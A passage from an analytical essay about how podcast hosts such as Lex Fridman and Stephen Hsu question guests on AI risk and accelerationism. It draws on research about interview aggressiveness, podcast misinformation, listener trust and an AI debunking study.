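That episode bears on another possible explanation, that hosts depend on their guests. Newspapers can report on people who refuse to speak to them, but an interview show needs guests who agree to appear. Guests can choose among hundreds of podcasts and avoid hosts who embarrass them.

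Comparing the interviews gives little support to the idea that access explains most of the leniency. If it did, hosts would be gentlest with the guests who are hardest to book, but Fridman pressed Zelenskyy. Verdon was not an especially powerful guest in December 2023, when he had just lost his anonymity and wanted to tell his story. Hsu had even less to fear from challenging him, because Verdon said he had come to be challenged.

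Access may matter more because guests choose their hosts than because hosts soften questions to keep guests. Guests who dislike hostile questions will tend to choose hosts who don't ask them, and those hosts will look lenient even if they never soften a question. Grading transcripts cannot detect this, because interviews that guests turned down have no transcripts.

The influence of business ties is similarly hard to isolate. The notes to Hoogland's episode of Manifold, *AI DOOM*, advertise jobs paying up to $500,000 at Mechanize, a start-up run by Hsu's "friends" that helps leading laboratories train models. Hsu's friends were therefore profiting from faster AI, which Hoogland feared, but Hsu still gave him a long and respectful hearing. As with the investors who hosted Verdon, the connection gave Hsu a motive to favor faster AI but does not show that he acted on it.

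### No editors, no fact-checkers

A podcast host who hears an unfamiliar claim has a few seconds to decide whether to interrupt, and most podcasts don't hold doubtful claims back for checking, as a newspaper editor can. This is a better explanation than sympathy for why Fridman lets claims pass, because he left false or exaggerated statements unchallenged from both Verdon and Yampolskiy, who hold opposing views on AI risk.

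The largest study of the problem, *Audible Reckoning* (2023), covers political podcasts. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution transcribed 36,603 episodes of 79 popular shows and used software to find passages resembling claims that PolitiFact or Snopes had already rated false. About 70 percent of the shows had shared at least one false or unsubstantiated claim. Steve Bannon's *War Room* had the highest rate, with such claims in almost a fifth of its episodes.

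The 70 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because the shows averaged about 463 episodes each. If only one episode in 400 contained such a claim, independently of the others, a show of that length would have about a 69 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − (399/400)^463). The large differences between shows are more informative because they suggest that hosts have considerable control over how often such claims appear.

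Neither number can be applied directly to technology interviews. Wirtschafter's method could find only claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and they rarely examine statements about chip registration or the thermodynamics of bacteria. It would probably have missed most of Verdon's errors. His interview would have appeared accurate because nobody had checked the subject, and the same is true of many other technical shows.

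A host who lets a false claim pass could have a correction added to the transcript after the recording, which would not require a newsroom staff. Fridman already publishes full, timestamped transcripts. Correcting Verdon's statement that everybody had to register their GPUs would have taken a sentence or two. Corrections would not help people who had already listened, but they would help anyone who later quoted the passage.

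### How researchers measure tough questions

In *Questioning Presidents* (2002), the sociologists Steven Clayman and John Heritage compared how journalists questioned Dwight Eisenhower and Ronald Reagan at press conferences. They graded the wording of each question by whether the reporter set the agenda with a statement of their own, asked directly or cautiously, pushed for a particular answer, and criticised the president. Reporters were far more deferential to Eisenhower than to Reagan.

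They and their colleagues later extended the work to more than 4,000 questions that reporters asked presidents between 1953 and 2000. Reporters became more aggressive over the period. They also asked tougher questions when unemployment or interest rates were rising, and gentler ones about foreign and military affairs. A president's popularity had no independent effect. Reporters were therefore responding to events and the subject as well as to the president.

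The challenge scale ignores wording, but Clayman and Heritage count questions that begin with words such as "Don't you think" as assertive, because these push for agreement. Fridman asked Yampolskiy several of them, including whether engineers were constantly worrying about safety. But he surrounded them with phrases such as "it just feels like", which make an objection easier to dismiss. He can disagree persistently while sounding as though he is thinking aloud, and this may be why listeners remember him as softer than he appears in the transcripts.

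The findings about presidents should apply only partly to podcasts. At a press conference, a second reporter can repeat a question that the president has avoided, and no single journalist has to keep the conversation pleasant. A podcast host is alone with the guest for two or three hours, but he can follow up as often as he likes, while a White House reporter rarely gets a second turn. The lesson about circumstances probably does apply, so e/acc's claims may get harder questions after an AI accident than they did in 2023, even from the same hosts.

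### Whether an objection changes listeners' minds

Podcast listeners seem inclined to believe what they hear. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,132 American adults in December 2022. About half had listened to a podcast in the previous year, and two-thirds of those had heard news discussed on one. Of those who had heard news, 87 percent expected it to be mostly accurate. Thirty-one percent trusted it more than news from other sources, and 15 percent trusted it less.

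Pew asked about news, and many people would not call a three-hour conversation about AI and physics news. They may be more sceptical of a founder with a company to promote, or less sceptical because they feel they know the host. Pew also measured what people expect in general and did not test whether they believed any particular false statement.

Nobody appears to have tested how a host's objections affect listeners' beliefs by playing one group an interview with the objections and another group the same interview without them. The closest recent evidence is a 2024 study in Science by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, in which 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI model. The model rebutted their reasons with specific evidence. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

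That result is encouraging for challenges that contain facts, but the participants had two advantages over podcast listeners. The AI replied to their own reasons, whereas a host replies to the guest's, and they had time to read the evidence. Many of Fridman's objections express doubt without giving evidence. They may still prompt some listeners to look further, but the study gives no reason to expect them to change beliefs by close to 20 percent.

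### What a long, friendly interview can do

A guest who has two hours can explain the parts of a view that a short clip would leave out. In his interview, Yampolskiy said that he supports narrow AI systems for problems such as disease, although his near-certainty of doom makes him sound like an opponent of technology. He also said he would lift a pause as soon as developers could explain, predict and control what they were building. He doubts they ever will, but he told listeners what would change his mind, which Andreessen never did for readers of his 2023 essay.

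Friendly questions can also draw out statements that opponents will find useful. Fridman was not trying to trap Yampolskiy, a prominent safety researcher, when he asked about regulation. Yampolskiy called legal limits on the size of training runs "security theater" because governments cannot enforce them for long. He cheerfully supported them anyway, since red tape would "take money away from compute towards lawyers" (1:29:31). Verdon, who has always suspected that some safety rules are meant to obstruct AI rather than make it safer, could cite this answer as confirmation.

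Verdon made a comparable admission when he told Fridman that e/acc pushes in one direction on purpose. Both men would probably have been less open with an adversarial interviewer. Fridman did not follow up on either remark, but anyone can now quote them with a timestamp.

This only works if the text is reliable. Fridman's transcripts are made by people and come with a warning about possible errors. Manifold's are harder to use, and a critic who wants to quote Hsu or his guests fairly still has to listen to the recording. In the transcript of Hoogland's episode, Hsu's question about the probability of a "Butlerian Jihad", the war against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, appears as a question about "Larry and Jihad", and Anthropic appears as "Philanthropic".
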